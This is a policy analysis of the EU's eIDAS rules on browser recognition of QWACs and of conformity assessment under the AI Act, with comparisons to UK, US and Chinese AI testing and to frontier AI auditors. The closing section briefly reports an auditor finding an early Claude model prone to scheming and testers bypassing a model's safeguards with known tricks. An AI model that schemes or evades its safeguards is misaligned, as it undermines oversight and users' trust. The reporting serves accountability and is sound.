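The researchers concluded that most arguments on both sides were logically sound but held only under certain conditions. For example, QWACs would expose browsing habits only if browsers contacted the provider at each visit, which neither the law nor the standards require. The researchers saw the dispute as one about authority, since hardly anyone disagreed about the cryptography. Sovereignty came up most often in the interviews, with 30 coded passages. The single market, a standard justification for EU legislation, came up once. These counts show what people chose to talk about, but the researchers deliberately did not grade the strength of the arguments.

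No browser maker or Commission official agreed to an interview, so the study covers the two parties with the most power over the outcome only through their documents. All five critics were academics. The study's funders included Luxembourg's digital ministry and PayPal, which has an interest in fighting imitation websites, though the published argument map gives both sides' rebuttals in full.

The researchers criticized the open letters for lacking nuance and reported that some signatories they interviewed did not know important parts of the legal background. They worried that overstatement here could damage scientists' credibility in debates where the evidence is more settled, such as those over weakening encrypted messaging. The criticism has some merit, as the remark about removed roots shows. But it rests on interviews with a handful of the more than 500 signatories, and the researchers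 generally judged arguments by the law as adopted, while the scientists were writing about a draft that they had only a few days to change.

They seem to have had some effect. Within a week of the letter, the Council listed the new sentence on browsers' freedom among the issues settled in the final stage of negotiations. No document shows that the letter caused the change, but the new sentence came closer to the request in the letter than anything the negotiators had offered before.

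### Which objections outlived the draft

The objection that browsers would have to accept any listed provider's key for encrypted connections applied mainly to the draft. Under the standards that followed the adopted text, a QWAC can secure a connection only if its issuer is also in the browser's root store. Otherwise, it accompanies an ordinary certificate, so a state that controls a QTSP gains no new power to intercept traffic. Mozilla itself welcomed the Parliament's vote, saying it had averted a threat to web security.

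The adopted article keeps the ban on extra requirements, and the strongest assurances to browser makers are still in a recital and a Commission statement, so the doubt about recitals remains. If a supervisor and a browser maker disagreed about a rule, a court would have to decide how much legal weight to give those assurances. The supervisor also keeps its role in deciding what happens after a precautionary measure.

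Neither the evidence on identity displays nor the question of cost depended on the draft's wording. Providers still have to satisfy two sets of auditors. A neutral expert in the interviews wondered how much attention an auditor would give to 100 QWACs at a company that had also issued two million signature certificates.

Supporters and critics in the interviews broadly agreed on one safeguard, compulsory public logging for QWACs. One critic thought Europe could just require it. Others feared that naming a particular technology would break the EU's rule that its laws be technology-neutral. The technical specification that Dikshit and colleagues examined did not mention logging.

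## The law in force and the split between identity and connection security

The revised eIDAS regulation entered into force on 20 May 2024. Its articles on browsers closely follow the 2023 draft, but browser makers still decide which certificates can secure a connection. One reason is a recital that supports a mild reading of the articles. The other is a European standard that lets a site state its identity in a separate certificate that isn't used for encryption.

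### What Articles 45 and 45a require

Article 45(1a) of the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2024/1183* (2024) requires browser makers to recognise QWACs, display the identity data in a user-friendly way, and ensure "support and interoperability". The five-year exemption for small companies appears only in the sentence on support and interoperability. Read literally, the article would require a start-up to display the identity data in QWACs from its first day but not to support them, which legislators are unlikely to have intended.

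Article 45(1b) rules out mandatory requirements for QWACs beyond those in the article's first paragraph, which refers to the regulation's list of what a QWAC must contain. It does not specify who must comply, so it presumably covers root programs as well as national governments.

Much of the 2023 dispute was about whether recognising a QWAC means using it for encryption or only accepting it as evidence of who owns the site, and neither article settles this.

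Article 45a forbids browser makers from taking measures contrary to these duties, but keeps the draft's exception for substantiated concerns about a breach or loss of integrity that affects identified certificates. A browser maker that uses the exception must write without undue delay to the Commission, the supervisor, the certificate's holder and its issuer, describing what it has done.

The supervisor must acknowledge the notice and investigate, but has no deadline. Unless it withdraws the certificate's qualified status, it must "request" that the browser maker end the measures. This leaves little room for a middle outcome when a provider has repaired a serious mistake, so that the supervisor has no ground to withdraw anything, but the browser maker still doubts the repair.

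"Request" is a weaker word than "require", which the regulation uses for supervisors' demands on providers. The supervisors' listed tasks also give them no power to order a browser maker to do anything. But a browser maker that ignored the request could no longer rely on the exception, and a provider could accuse it of breaking the law.

### How much a court could rest on Recital 65

Recital 65 (Recital 32 in the draft) fills the gap in the articles by describing recognition as accepting a QWAC as evidence of who owns a domain. Browser makers may display that identity "by technical means of their choice", and the duty to recognise QWACs does not affect their freedom over web security, domain authentication and encryption.

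The scientists who criticised the draft doubted that a recital could have so much legal effect. In Nilsson (1998), the EU's Court of Justice held that a preamble has no binding legal force and cannot justify departing from the provisions that follow it. If Article 45 clearly obliged browsers to accept QWACs for encryption, Recital 65 could not exempt them.

The article is not that clear, however, and courts use recitals to interpret open words such as "recognised". A judge could also consider the Commission's assurance to browser makers at the time of the vote. The browser makers probably have the better case on this point.

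Browser vendors have a weaker case under the ban on extra requirements, because its wording leaves less to interpret. Suppose a site secures its connections with a QWAC, and Chrome rejects the certificate because it isn't in a public log. The certificate's provider could argue that Google had imposed a mandatory requirement on a QWAC. It could also argue that the regulation defines a website certificate as one that makes it possible to authenticate a website, which a certificate that triggers a warning page does not do. Google could answer that its rule applies to every certificate that secures a connection, and that the provider can still state the site's identity in another way. A national court would hear the case and could refer the question to the Court of Justice.

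The browser makers' position improved in December 2025, and they no longer depend on a recital alone. *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2025/2527* (2025) repeats the assurance in its recitals. More importantly, its binding annex makes a specification from the standards body ETSI the reference for QWACs in browsers. Under that specification, browsers are to apply their own security rules first. However, the European Commission can replace the specification later, and an implementing regulation cannot override the law it implements.

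### One certificate or two

The specification, TS 119 411-5 (ETSI, 2025), defines two designs. A 1-QWAC both secures the connection and identifies the website's owner. The provider issues it under one of ETSI's stricter vetting profiles, and the website installs it like any other certificate. The browser first checks it against its own root store and security policy, as it would an ordinary certificate. If the certificate fails, the process stops, and the browser may display a warning page. If it passes, the browser checks that the certificate is marked as a QWAC, that its issuer is on an EU trusted list for this service, and that the dates, domain and format are right. The browser displays the owner's identity only if these checks also pass. A 1-QWAC therefore needs an issuer that both the browser maker and an EU state have approved.

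ETSI also advises browser makers to publish how they admit and remove CAs, to answer providers' questions within 14 days, and to show that any new rule for 1-QWACs improves security or privacy. Browser makers need not follow this advice, but it would provide part of the fair procedure that removed CAs have lacked.

Many qualified providers could not use the 1-QWAC design. In a talk, Mozilla (2022) counted 20 QWAC providers that had not applied to join the root store, four that had withdrawn their applications, one that had been refused and seven whose applications were still pending. A regulator told Dikshit and colleagues that every CA issuing QWACs was already in the root stores, which may have been true of those that actively sold them.

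A 2-QWAC serves these providers by using an ordinary certificate to secure the connection and the QWAC only to identify the site's owner. Browser makers had wanted something of this kind. CCADB's *Qualified Website Authentication Certificates Interoperability* records their objections to an earlier ETSI method of linking the two certificates, which they thought was bad for privacy and hard to deploy. Mozilla's 2022 talk also favoured keeping QWACs separate from TLS and the root stores.

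### How a 2-QWAC would work on a real site

The European Commission's *ntQWAC pilot* tried an early version of the idea on nowina.lu. The site had a free DV certificate from Let's Encrypt and a separate QWAC. A script on the page used a web service to check the two together and showed the result in a banner. An impostor could have drawn a similar banner on a fake page, so it matters that the browser does the checking in ETSI's design.

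To adopt that design, the site's operator would keep the Let's Encrypt certificate for connections and get a 2-QWAC from a QTSP. The operator would then create a small file, called a binding, that contains a digital fingerprint of the Let's Encrypt certificate, and sign it with the QWAC's private key. Finally, the operator would put the file on the site and set the server to send a link to it along with each page. A visitor's browser would then follow these steps:

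1. It connects to nowina.lu and checks the Let's Encrypt certificate against its own root store and security rules. If the check fails, the browser ignores the QWAC.
2. It looks for the link to the binding in the server's response.
3. It downloads the binding and checks its format.
4. It checks that the QWAC inside the binding covers nowina.lu, is in date and comes from an issuer on an EU trusted list.
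5. It verifies the signature on the binding.
6. It checks that the binding lists the certificate from step 1.
7. It displays the owner's identity and marks it as qualified under EU law.

In *QWAC Technical Details Emerge*, Ristić (2025), who writes a newsletter on web encryption, points out that this takes much more work than a 1-QWAC because browsers need new code for almost every step and hosting companies must add the bindings to their automatic certificate systems. Each new certificate has a new fingerprint, so the site also needs a new binding at each renewal, or about eight a year once certificates last at most 47 days. Ristić also feared that browsers would each pick a different design and force sites to support both. This has not happened with Firefox and Chromium, which have code for both.

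Another weakness of 2-QWACs is that ETSI's specification assigns them QNCP-w-gen, the weakest of the vetting profiles. The display rules are the same for both designs, so a visitor may see the same mark whether the provider vetted the owner thoroughly or lightly.

### Why a 2-QWAC cannot intercept traffic

Suppose a government controls a QTSP and wants to read the traffic between a bank and its customers. It can order a false 2-QWAC for the bank's real domain, but its interception equipment cannot use that certificate to answer the customers' browsers. Providers mark a 2-QWAC as valid only for signing bindings, and the QTSP's root may not be in any browser's root store. The government would still need a false ordinary certificate from a CA that browsers trust, as it would have before Article 45.

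With such a certificate, the interception would work with or without a false QWAC, which would only add the bank's name to a panel in the browser. The government could not reuse the bank's own binding, because that file lists the bank's certificates and not the false one.

A genuine 2-QWAC doesn't protect the bank's customers from this attack either, because the equipment can leave out the link to the binding. The browser then displays no owner and gives no warning. Google's 2019 experiment suggests that few customers would notice.

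The risk would return if browsers accepted a key for encryption merely because its owner was on an EU trusted list. Chromium already contains the keys, and *Populate EUTL in TrustStoreChrome* records how developers built the EU lists into the program as the trust store for QWAC issuers. Only the browser's logic prevents it from using them to authenticate connections, and a programming error could break that separation. The Court of Justice could also decide that browsers must accept 1-QWACs from issuers outside their root stores, or the Commission could adopt a standard without ETSI's first step. Either change would be most dangerous if the ban on extra requirements also prevented browser makers from demanding public logs.

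### When the duty begins

Formally, browser makers have had their Article 45 duties since May 2024. Better Regulation's *Article 45a Cybersecurity precautionary measures* (2024), an entry in a legal database, gives 20 May 2024 as the start of the article's current version. Article 45 has no separate starting date for browser makers' duties, although the same law sets such dates elsewhere, such as the 24 months states have to provide digital wallets. The implementing regulation applies from 6 January 2027, but no provision makes that the day the duties start.

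Until the standards on the Commission's list apply, it is hard to establish which certificates the browser makers' duties cover. Browser makers must recognise QWACs issued in accordance with the first paragraph of Article 45, under which assessors are to use those standards. The Commission had to adopt the list by 21 May 2025 but did so only on 16 December, and then delayed its application for a year to give auditors time to examine the providers.

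The duty to recognize certificates with the required contents is likely to have practical force from 6 January 2027. A provider could argue that the duty has applied since 2024, but a browser maker could reasonably reply that it could not have known which technical format to support. Mozilla seems to share this view, since its *Firefox Security & Privacy Newsletter 2026 Q2* (2026) called the requirements "upcoming" more than two years after the law took effect.

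The new list also preserves the use of QWACs in payments. For connections outside a browser, such as those between a budgeting app and a bank, providers can follow older ETSI standards and do not have to use either of the browser designs.

### What browser makers have built

Firefox has verified and displayed QWACs since version 153, released on 21 July 2026, according to Mozilla's *153.0 Firefox Release* (2026). The change applies to desktop computers and does not affect Firefox for Android, as Keeler stated in the release note request in *enable QWACs by default on desktop*. Mozilla had already built a QWAC display for Firefox Focus, its simpler mobile browser, in version 150, according to Keeler's *qwacs ui for focus*.

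On a desktop, a user can find the website owner's name by clicking the icon beside the web address and opening the security section of the panel. Mozilla's automated tests check that this section contains a line about qualified status, the words "Certificate issued to:", and the organisation's name and location.

Mozilla's code checks for a 2-QWAC first, then tests whether the connection's own certificate is a 1-QWAC. The code runs after the browser has set up the connection, so a QWAC cannot make the browser accept a connection that failed the normal checks. According to comments in the code, two ETSI documents conflict on whether the binding should include a certain field. Mozilla followed Chrome's choice so that the same file would work in both browsers.

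Chrome's code (Chromium, 2025) tests for a 1-QWAC first and looks for a 2-QWAC only when the connection has a valid certificate that is not a 1-QWAC. It fetches the binding from the website itself, without sending cookies, so the QTSP does not learn from this step who visits the site. Chromium's *VerifyQWACs* changed the icon and text of the certificate entry in Page Info, the panel that opens from the icon next to the address. The change is behind a feature flag, which lets Google turn it on or off.

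Microsoft builds Edge on Chromium and can use the same code. Apple appears to have said little publicly about its plans for Safari. Neither company is small enough to qualify for the exemption.

Few people will see the identity in these panels. People rarely opened Chrome's panel when Google hid the company name in 2019, and Firefox's design requires another click. Providers may complain that this is not the "user-friendly manner" of display that Article 45 requires. Browser makers can cite Recital 65, which lets them choose how to display the identity, and their own research showing that the old indicator achieved little.

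### If a provider issues a false certificate

A fraudster who owns a look-alike domain with a valid DV certificate could use forged company papers to deceive a QTSP into issuing a 2-QWAC in a bank's name. A visitor who opened the browser's panel would then see the bank's legal name, marked as qualified.

The bank may take some time to find out. ETSI's specification does not require public logging of 2-QWACs, and the DV certificate in the CT logs does not mention the bank's name. Once a defrauded customer complains, the bank can alert the provider, its supervisor and the browser makers, whose powers differ:

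| Who acts | What they can do | On what evidence | How fast | Who can overrule them |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Browser maker, on the connection | Reject a certificate or remove a root | Its own judgment | Usually within a day | Probably only a court |
| Browser maker, on the identity display | Suspend an identified certificate or set | Substantiated concerns about a breach or loss of integrity | At once, with written notice | The home supervisor, by request, and then a court |
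| Provider | Revoke the certificate | Its own findings | At once | Its supervisor or a court |
| Home supervisor | Order repairs or withdraw qualified status | Failure to meet the regulation | No fixed deadline | National courts |
| Supervisor in another state | Ask the home supervisor to act | Its own concerns | No fixed deadline | The home supervisor, by refusing |

The Commission receives the browser maker's notice but has no decision to make in this procedure.

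A browser maker would probably stop displaying the false identity that day. The provider might object that there was no security breach because nobody had broken into its systems. The browser maker could reply that a certificate with a false name has lost its integrity, which seems the more sensible reading. It can also block the whole site for phishing, which protects customers better. Article 45a does not prevent this, because the block is a judgment about the site, not its QWAC.

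Conflict is more likely if the browser maker goes further and hides every QWAC that the provider issued after the same faulty check. Those certificates arguably form an identified set. If the provider then tightens its checks and the supervisor lets it keep its status, the supervisor must ask the browser maker to display the certificates again, even if the browser maker still thinks the provider is careless.

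A false 1-QWAC for the bank's real domain would be more dangerous, because an interceptor could use it to read customers' traffic. Google would also be freer to act, since it could remove the provider's root from Chrome's store as it would any other CA's. It might send the Article 45a notices as a precaution, because the certificate is also a QWAC. If the supervisor sided with the provider, the supervisor's request could apply to the identity display but, according to Recital 65, could not put the provider back in the root store.

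The split also means that a CA can lose browsers' trust for connections and still have the names it checks shown to users. Chrome stopped accepting new Netlock certificates for connections in 2025. If Netlock's qualified status covers website certificates, it could sell 2-QWACs to sites that use another CA's certificate for encryption. A poor record alone would not then entitle Chrome to hide the names that Netlock had checked.

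Chrome's decision on P-256 could test the exception early in 2027. Chrome plans to stop trusting P-256 CA keys for connections on 15 March 2027, which Recital 65 appears to allow. Google might also want to stop displaying identities from QTSPs that sign their 2-QWACs with such keys. It would then need to substantiate its concerns to the supervisors, although it has not published the discovery behind its deadline. It could show them the evidence in confidence, but each supervisor would decide for itself whether that was enough, and they might disagree.

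## How states designate the bodies that certify AI systems

The EU's 2024 AI Act regulates AI systems according to their risks. Like eIDAS, it relies on assessors that companies hire and pay. An assessor becomes a notified body when an EU state designates it to examine products. Most high-risk AI systems will never go to a notified body, because the Act lets their makers do the assessment.

The rules for high-risk systems do not apply yet. The Digital Omnibus on AI, an amending law in force since July 2026, postponed them from August 2026 to 2 December 2027 for uses listed in the Act, such as recruitment and face recognition. For AI in regulated products, such as medical devices, they will apply from 2 August 2028, a year later than planned. The European Commission's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2025), which proposed a delay, reported that states were late in designating authorities and assessors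 and that the necessary technical standards were missing.

Under the amended AI Act, as marked up in law firm Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), the rules will cover a system already on sale before those dates only if its design changes significantly afterwards. Systems meant for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 whether or not their design changes.

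### Which systems need an outside assessor

Under the Act, software that recognises banned fans from camera images at a football stadium is a high-risk use of biometrics, the only listed area in which the Act may require a notified body. Software that ranks job applicants is also high-risk, but its provider does its own check, signs a declaration that the software complies, and can then start selling it.

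| Kind of system | Who assesses it before sale | Rules apply from |
|---|---|---|
| Biometrics, such as recognising faces at a distance | A notified body, unless the provider has fully applied official standards and chooses to assess the system itself | 2 December 2027 |
| Other listed uses, such as recruitment, education and credit scoring | The provider | 2 December 2027 |
| AI in products such as medical devices and lifts | Whoever the law on that product requires | 2 August 2028 |
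| AI in cars and aircraft | Nobody under the AI Act | Set by the rules for those sectors |

Under the Act, a "provider" is a company that develops a system and sells it under its own name. A provider may also conclude that a system in a listed area is not high-risk, for example because it performs only a narrow procedural task. The provider must then register the system. An authority can overrule that conclusion, and can fine the provider if it misclassified the system to avoid the rules.

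For products, the AI Act borrows its categories from older laws. AI in a lift or a medical device counts as high-risk only if the law on that product already requires an outside assessor. Jacobs, Kuch and colleagues (2026), in *Conformity assessment procedures under the AI Act*, argue that this approach neglects risks specific to AI. They work for Germany's accreditation body, which has an interest in how the EU uses assessors, but their point holds because a category that predates the AI Act cannot reflect what adding AI does to a product.

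There are practical reasons to let providers assess most systems themselves. Software changes often, and qualified assessors are scarce. The Commission can extend outside assessment to the other listed uses without a new law, but it must first consider how well self-assessment works and whether notified bodies have enough capacity. Browser makers never let CAs audit themselves, but a careless CA can harm people who aren't its customers. A bad recruitment tool harms only the people who apply through it, though a popular one could affect millions.

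### From standards to a certificate

The stadium company would start with harmonised standards, which European standards bodies write at the Commission's request. Once the Commission has published a reference to a standard in the EU's Official Journal, authorities must presume that a system following the standard meets the requirements the standard covers, unless someone shows that it doesn't.

Almost none of these standards are ready. The Commission requested them in May 2023 with a deadline of April 2025, later extended to August 2025, and the standards bodies missed both dates, according to European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025, updated October 2026). CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026) announced the first standard in July. It covers quality management, meaning how a provider organises its work, and took legal effect on 14 October, according to Digital Policy Alert,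 a database of technology regulation. Standards for the AI systems themselves are still in development.

Because of this gap, the stadium company must go to a notified body if it cannot apply standards for everything the Act requires of its system. If the standards arrive in time and the company follows them fully, it may assess itself. Finishing the standards will therefore make outside assessment optional in the one listed area where the Act now requires it. If the standards bodies fail to deliver, the Commission can write substitute specifications, which would have the same effect.

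The company may choose any notified body in the EU but must declare that it has not made the same application to another. Notified bodies must also tell one another about certificates they refuse, which makes it harder for a company to apply to one after another until one approves. The notified body first examines the company's quality management, then the technical documentation for the system. It can demand further tests, and it must run its own if the company's tests are unsatisfactory.

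If the system passes, the notified body issues a certificate valid for at most four years, or five for AI in regulated products. The company signs a declaration of conformity, adds the CE mark with the notified body's number, and registers the system in an EU database with a copy of the certificate. Outsiders will be able to see who issued the certificate, much as they can in Certificate Transparency logs, but they will not see the test results.

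The notified body periodically audits the company's quality management. The company must report any change that could affect compliance, and a substantial modification requires a new assessment. Changes that a system undergoes by learning after sale don't require one, as long as the company described them in advance.

If the system stops meeting the requirements, the notified body must suspend, restrict or withdraw the certificate, unless the company fixes the fault by a deadline. The body must give reasons for its decision, and the company can appeal. eIDAS also protects providers that fix faults in time.

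National market surveillance authorities, which police products already on sale, can act separately. They can give a company at most 15 working days to correct, withdraw or recall a system, and can take the system off their national market if the company does nothing. Other states and the Commission then have three months to object. If nobody objects, every state must take appropriate measures too; otherwise, the Commission decides within six months of the original notice. An authority can even act against a system that meets every requirement but endangers people.

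### Who approves the assessor

Each state names a notifying authority, which examines applicants to become notified bodies or has the national accreditation body examine them. Applicants must be independent of the providers they assess and of those providers' competitors. They may not sell consultancy that could compromise their judgement. They need staff who understand AI, and liability insurance unless the state bears the liability.

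The authority then notifies the Commission and the other states. They have two weeks to object if the applicant is accredited and two months if it is not, and the Commission settles any dispute. Under eIDAS, a state can add a provider to its trusted list without approval from the Commission or other states.

The Commission can also investigate a notified body that seems incompetent. If it finds that the body no longer qualifies, it asks the state to act. If the state does not, the Commission can suspend or withdraw the designation itself. It has no such power over qualified trust service providers. The AI Act thus offers some protection against one lenient state approving bad assessors for the whole EU.

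A notified body that loses its designation must tell its clients within 10 days. The notifying authority must require it to withdraw any certificates it should not have issued. Other certificates can stay valid for nine months, provided the authorities see no risk and another notified body takes responsibility for them. Symantec's customers had a similar amount of time to replace their certificates after browsers decided to stop trusting the company.

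If police, immigration or asylum authorities are going to use a biometric system that needs outside assessment, a market surveillance authority must assess it instead of a private notified body. This is often the national data protection authority. One public body therefore judges a surveillance tool that another wants to use, which is less concerning than it might seem because data protection authorities are independent by law.

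### How many notified bodies there are

There are probably no, or almost no, notified bodies for AI in late 2026. States have had to apply the rules on designation since August 2025, but by 17 June 2026 only nine of the 27 EU states had named both a notifying authority and a market surveillance authority, according to the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that tracks the AI Act. Germany's implementing law cleared the upper house of its parliament only in July, according to *KI-MIG*, a statement from TÜV-Verband, the association of German technical inspection companies.

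Team-NB, an association of notified bodies for medical devices, estimated in May 2026 that designation might begin in early 2027, which would leave less than two years to approve the assessors and then assess the products. The association warned of bottlenecks and said that late standards would complicate each assessment. Its members would do much of this work and have an interest in easier terms, but the dates support its concerns.

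The Omnibus tries to speed up designation. Bodies that already assess products under other EU laws can use a single application where those laws allow it, and have until 28 January 2028 to apply. In the meantime, they may assess AI in those products if their existing designation covers the AI Act's main requirements on independence and expertise. As a result, some of the first official AI assessors will have worked mostly outside AI.

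### What the assessor missed at PIP

The best-known failure of a notified body involved Poly Implant Prothèse (PIP), a French breast implant manufacturer. PIP filled many of its implants with cheap industrial silicone instead of the gel it had declared, and hundreds of thousands of women received them. TÜV Rheinland, a German notified body, had approved PIP's quality system and kept renewing its approval. French inspectors uncovered the fraud in 2010, after surgeons reported an unusual number of ruptures.

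TÜV Rheinland visited PIP's factory eight times between 1998 and 2008 and announced every visit. It never examined PIP's business records or had the implants tested, as the EU's Court of Justice recounted in Schmitt v TÜV Rheinland (2017). PIP hid the industrial silicone from the inspectors. TÜV Rheinland was itself a victim of the fraud, as it argued, but comparing PIP's purchases of approved gel with its implant sales could have exposed the deception.

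The case reached the Court of Justice after a German patient, Elisabeth Schmitt, sued TÜV Rheinland. The court held that notified bodies had no general duty to make unannounced visits, test devices or read business records, but had to take all necessary steps if they had evidence that a device might not comply. It also held that the procedure exists to protect patients, but left it to national law whether patients could claim compensation from a notified body.

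National courts then reached different results. Germany's Federal Court of Justice rejected Schmitt's claim in 2017, but in another case in 2020 it accepted that patients can in principle sue a notified body that breaches its duties. French courts contradicted one another for years, until appeal courts in Aix-en-Provence and Paris found TÜV Rheinland negligent in 2021.

The EU tightened its rules on medical devices after the PIP scandal. Notified bodies must now make an unannounced visit to each manufacturer of higher-risk devices at least once every five years and test samples. The AI Act's procedure requires periodic audits, gives the assessor access to the provider's premises, and says that the assessor "may" run additional tests, but it does not mention unannounced visits. A provider could get a certificate for one version of its software and sell another, roughly as PIP did with silicone,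 and the assessor would depend mainly on the provider to report the change.

The AI Act also leaves victims in much the same position as Schmitt. Notified bodies must carry insurance, but the Act does not presume they were at fault, whereas eIDAS does presume this of qualified trust service providers. Someone wrongly turned away from the stadium would probably have to prove the assessor's negligence under national law.

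The PIP case shows that an assessor that relies on a company's documents and warns the company before visiting can miss a fraud for a decade. Surgeons and inspectors who had not relied on PIP's account discovered the fraud. Because PIP is a single case and involved deliberate fraud, it cannot show how often designated assessors fail.

### The AI Office and general-purpose models

General-purpose models, such as those behind chatbots, are not certified, and their developers do not need an assessor's approval before release. Developers must document their models, and those with the most capable models, which the Act calls models with systemic risk, must also evaluate them and reduce serious dangers. The European Commission's AI Office enforces these duties.

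The AI Office can demand documents and evaluate a model, itself or through independent experts it appoints. If it finds a serious problem, the Commission can ask the developer to add safeguards or to restrict, withdraw or recall the model. Since August 2026 the Commission has also been able to fine developers up to 3 per cent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. A panel of independent scientists can alert the Office to a dangerous model. These powers are better suited to problems that appear after release than to those that earlier testing might have caught.

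Developers who sign the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, a voluntary code published in July 2025, agree to have qualified independent evaluators test models with systemic risk, in addition to running their own tests. A developer may skip the independent tests if the model is about as safe as one it has already shown to be acceptable, or if it searched early for a suitable evaluator and found none. The developer chooses the evaluator, and no state keeps a list of approved ones.

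The Commission presents the code as a practical way to comply, but following it does not create a legal presumption of conformity. Only harmonised standards can do that, and European Parliament Research notes that the Commission had not requested any for general-purpose models by October 2026.

The Omnibus also gave the AI Office sole responsibility for supervising many AI systems built by the developer of their underlying model, and for AI in very large online platforms and search engines. Some of these systems will need an outside assessment, for which the AI Office is responsible. The Commission assigns the work to a notified body and can remove that body from the task immediately if it performs badly.

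If a large AI developer built stadium software on its own model, it would therefore pay the assessor without choosing it. Scholars have long criticised the AI Act for relying on private assessors hired by the companies they judge, as Jacobs and colleagues recount. The Omnibus partly solves this problem, but only for this group of systems. A smaller company with the same product would still pick its own assessor.

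### States that test without licensing

The UK's AI Security Institute, a government body founded in 2023, tests advanced models, often before their release. Its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), is part of the US standards agency. Developers give both bodies access to their models under voluntary agreements. Neither issues certificates or can block a release.

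In 2024 the two institutes, then under other names, tested a new version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet before its release. The US institute found that publicly known tricks got past the model's safeguards in most cases. Anthropic was still free to release the model, and it did so.

This arrangement avoids some of the weaknesses of notified bodies. Developers do not pay the institutes for approval, so the institutes have no clients to lose, and they can change their tests without waiting for a standard. But a developer that dislikes the results can refuse access next time, which may make the testers more cautious about what they publish. Developers cannot refuse access to models that anyone can download, so CAISI could evaluate models from the Chinese company DeepSeek in 2025 without the company's cooperation.

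### China's filing system

China examines services before the public can use them. Under rules in force since August 2023, a company whose generative AI service could influence public opinion or mobilise people must carry out a security assessment and file with the Cyberspace Administration of China, the internet regulator. Companies apply through the regulator's provincial office. Officials review the documents and test the service, and the regulator publishes a list of services that have passed. More than 300 had passed by the end of 2024.

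The process is formally a filing, but it works much like a licence because a service cannot lawfully open to the public without completing it. The rules do not cover AI that a company uses only internally.

A 2024 document from China's cybersecurity standards committee sets out tests for AI systems. The company, or an assessor it hires, needs a bank of at least 2,000 questions covering 31 kinds of risk. It draws at least 1,000 of them at random, and at least 90 per cent of the system's answers must be acceptable. The risks include discrimination, breaches of privacy, and content that undermines state power or "core socialist values".

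Unlike the British and American institutes, China's regulator can stop a release, and it already applies numerical thresholds while the EU is still finishing its standards. The same power lets the state decide what chatbots may say about it. A company that loses its place has no independent assessor to turn to, and outsiders cannot see why a service failed.

### What official assessors may demand to see

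Unlike a CA, a notified body has no key that a state could use to intercept traffic, but it may receive sensitive material. For the stadium system, that could include the face images used for training.

| Who asks | What they may obtain | Main limits |
|---|---|---|
| Notified body | Training, validation and testing data; the trained model and its parameters | Data only where relevant and necessary; the model only on a reasoned request after all other reasonable means have failed |
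| Market surveillance authority | Documentation and data sets; source code; logs that the provider controls | Source code only if it is necessary and tests based on the data and documents were insufficient; logs on a reasoned request |
| AI Office, for general-purpose models | Documents; access to the model, including source code | It must state its legal basis, purpose and reasons |
| AI Office, for systems it supervises | The same access as a market surveillance authority; explanations of the system; inspections on site | Court authorisation for inspections where the law requires it; use only for enforcing the AI Act |

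Everyone who handles this material has a duty of confidentiality. Authorities may request only what is strictly necessary to judge the risk and do their work. They must protect it, and delete it once they no longer need it. EU data protection law still applies, including to training data and logs that identify people.

A notified body does not have to keep information secret from the national authority that designated it. That authority can demand all relevant documentation, including the provider's. A French company that picks a Hungarian assessor therefore lets the Hungarian state lawfully obtain its technical files. This is reasonable, since an authority cannot supervise an assessor without seeing its work, but it gives companies a reason to care which state designated the assessor. The Act rightly makes a copy of a model's parameters the hardest thing to obtain, since it would be the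 most valuable thing to steal.

The Act does not give officials a general right to read people's conversations with a chatbot. The closest power is the AI Office's new ability to order a company to keep all the data and documents the Office considers necessary for an investigation. Such an order could cover users' chats that the company might otherwise have deleted. The AI Office would still have to justify any demand to see them, and the company could challenge a binding decision in the Court of Justice.

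China's rules give companies less protection. When the regulator inspects a service, the company must explain the source, scale and type of its training data and how its algorithm works, and provide any technical and data support officials need. Officials must keep trade secrets and personal information confidential, but the same rules that govern a chatbot's entry to the market also require its operator to report to the authorities users who do something illegal with the service.

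European states disclose less about their own AI systems. Police and immigration authorities that develop a high-risk system keep its technical documentation on their premises, where only inspectors with security clearance may read it. They register the system in a non-public section of the EU database. The EU AI Act does not apply to AI that states use exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes, so an intelligence agency that uses face recognition only for those purposes needs no assessor or certificate.

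## How private and independent AI auditors are chosen and checked

A few small organisations do most of the auditing of the most advanced AI developers. The developers decide which auditors to invite, what to show them and, often, what they may publish. Several schemes would give some of these choices to someone else, such as a state agency or an insurer.

### Who audits frontier developers now

The best-known auditor is METR, a Californian non-profit that measures how well AI systems carry out long tasks without help. Others include Apollo Research in London, which tests AI models for deception, and Redwood Research, another Californian non-profit.

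Auditors' findings often reach the public through the developer's system card, a document on a new model's tests and risks. In 2025, Anthropic disclosed in its card for Claude Opus 4 that Apollo had tested an early version, found it unusually prone to scheming, and advised against releasing it. Anthropic trained the model further and released a later version. Anthropic wrote the card itself, and no rule required it to include Apollo's advice.

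Developers may also review what auditors write. In 2025, METR examined how OpenAI had tested the harm that malicious users could do by retraining gpt-oss, a model anyone can download. OpenAI listed in the model's card which recommendations it had followed and why, and it reviewed METR's text before publication. METR (2025) reports that its conclusions did not change, but that OpenAI asked it to remove a reference to an earlier draft of OpenAI's paper because the company treats drafts as confidential. METR had used the draft to discuss how OpenAI responded to its advice on risk thresholds, so the removal cost readers some evidence of whether the audit had made a difference.

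Anthropic gave METR more information in 2026, when it sent METR an unredacted copy of its report on the catastrophic risks of sabotage by Claude Opus 4.6. METR (2026) discussed the redactions in its review, so readers who could not see the full report could still learn what an outsider thought of them.

In May, METR (2026) reviewed the section of another Anthropic report on the danger of AI automating AI research, and judged that it did not adequately support its conclusion. METR also published an updated review and expected Anthropic to revise the public report. According to METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* (2026), the evidence included five passages missing from the public version, a draft of Anthropic's internal review and answers to more than two dozen questions. Auditors in any industry rarely criticize a client's safety case in public.

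Anthropic still decides when to invite METR. Its Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body meant to hold the company to its public mission, may also request an outside review of a risk report. The Trust had not done so for the August 2026 report (Zvi, 2026, *Anthropic Risk Report*).

### A pilot with four companies

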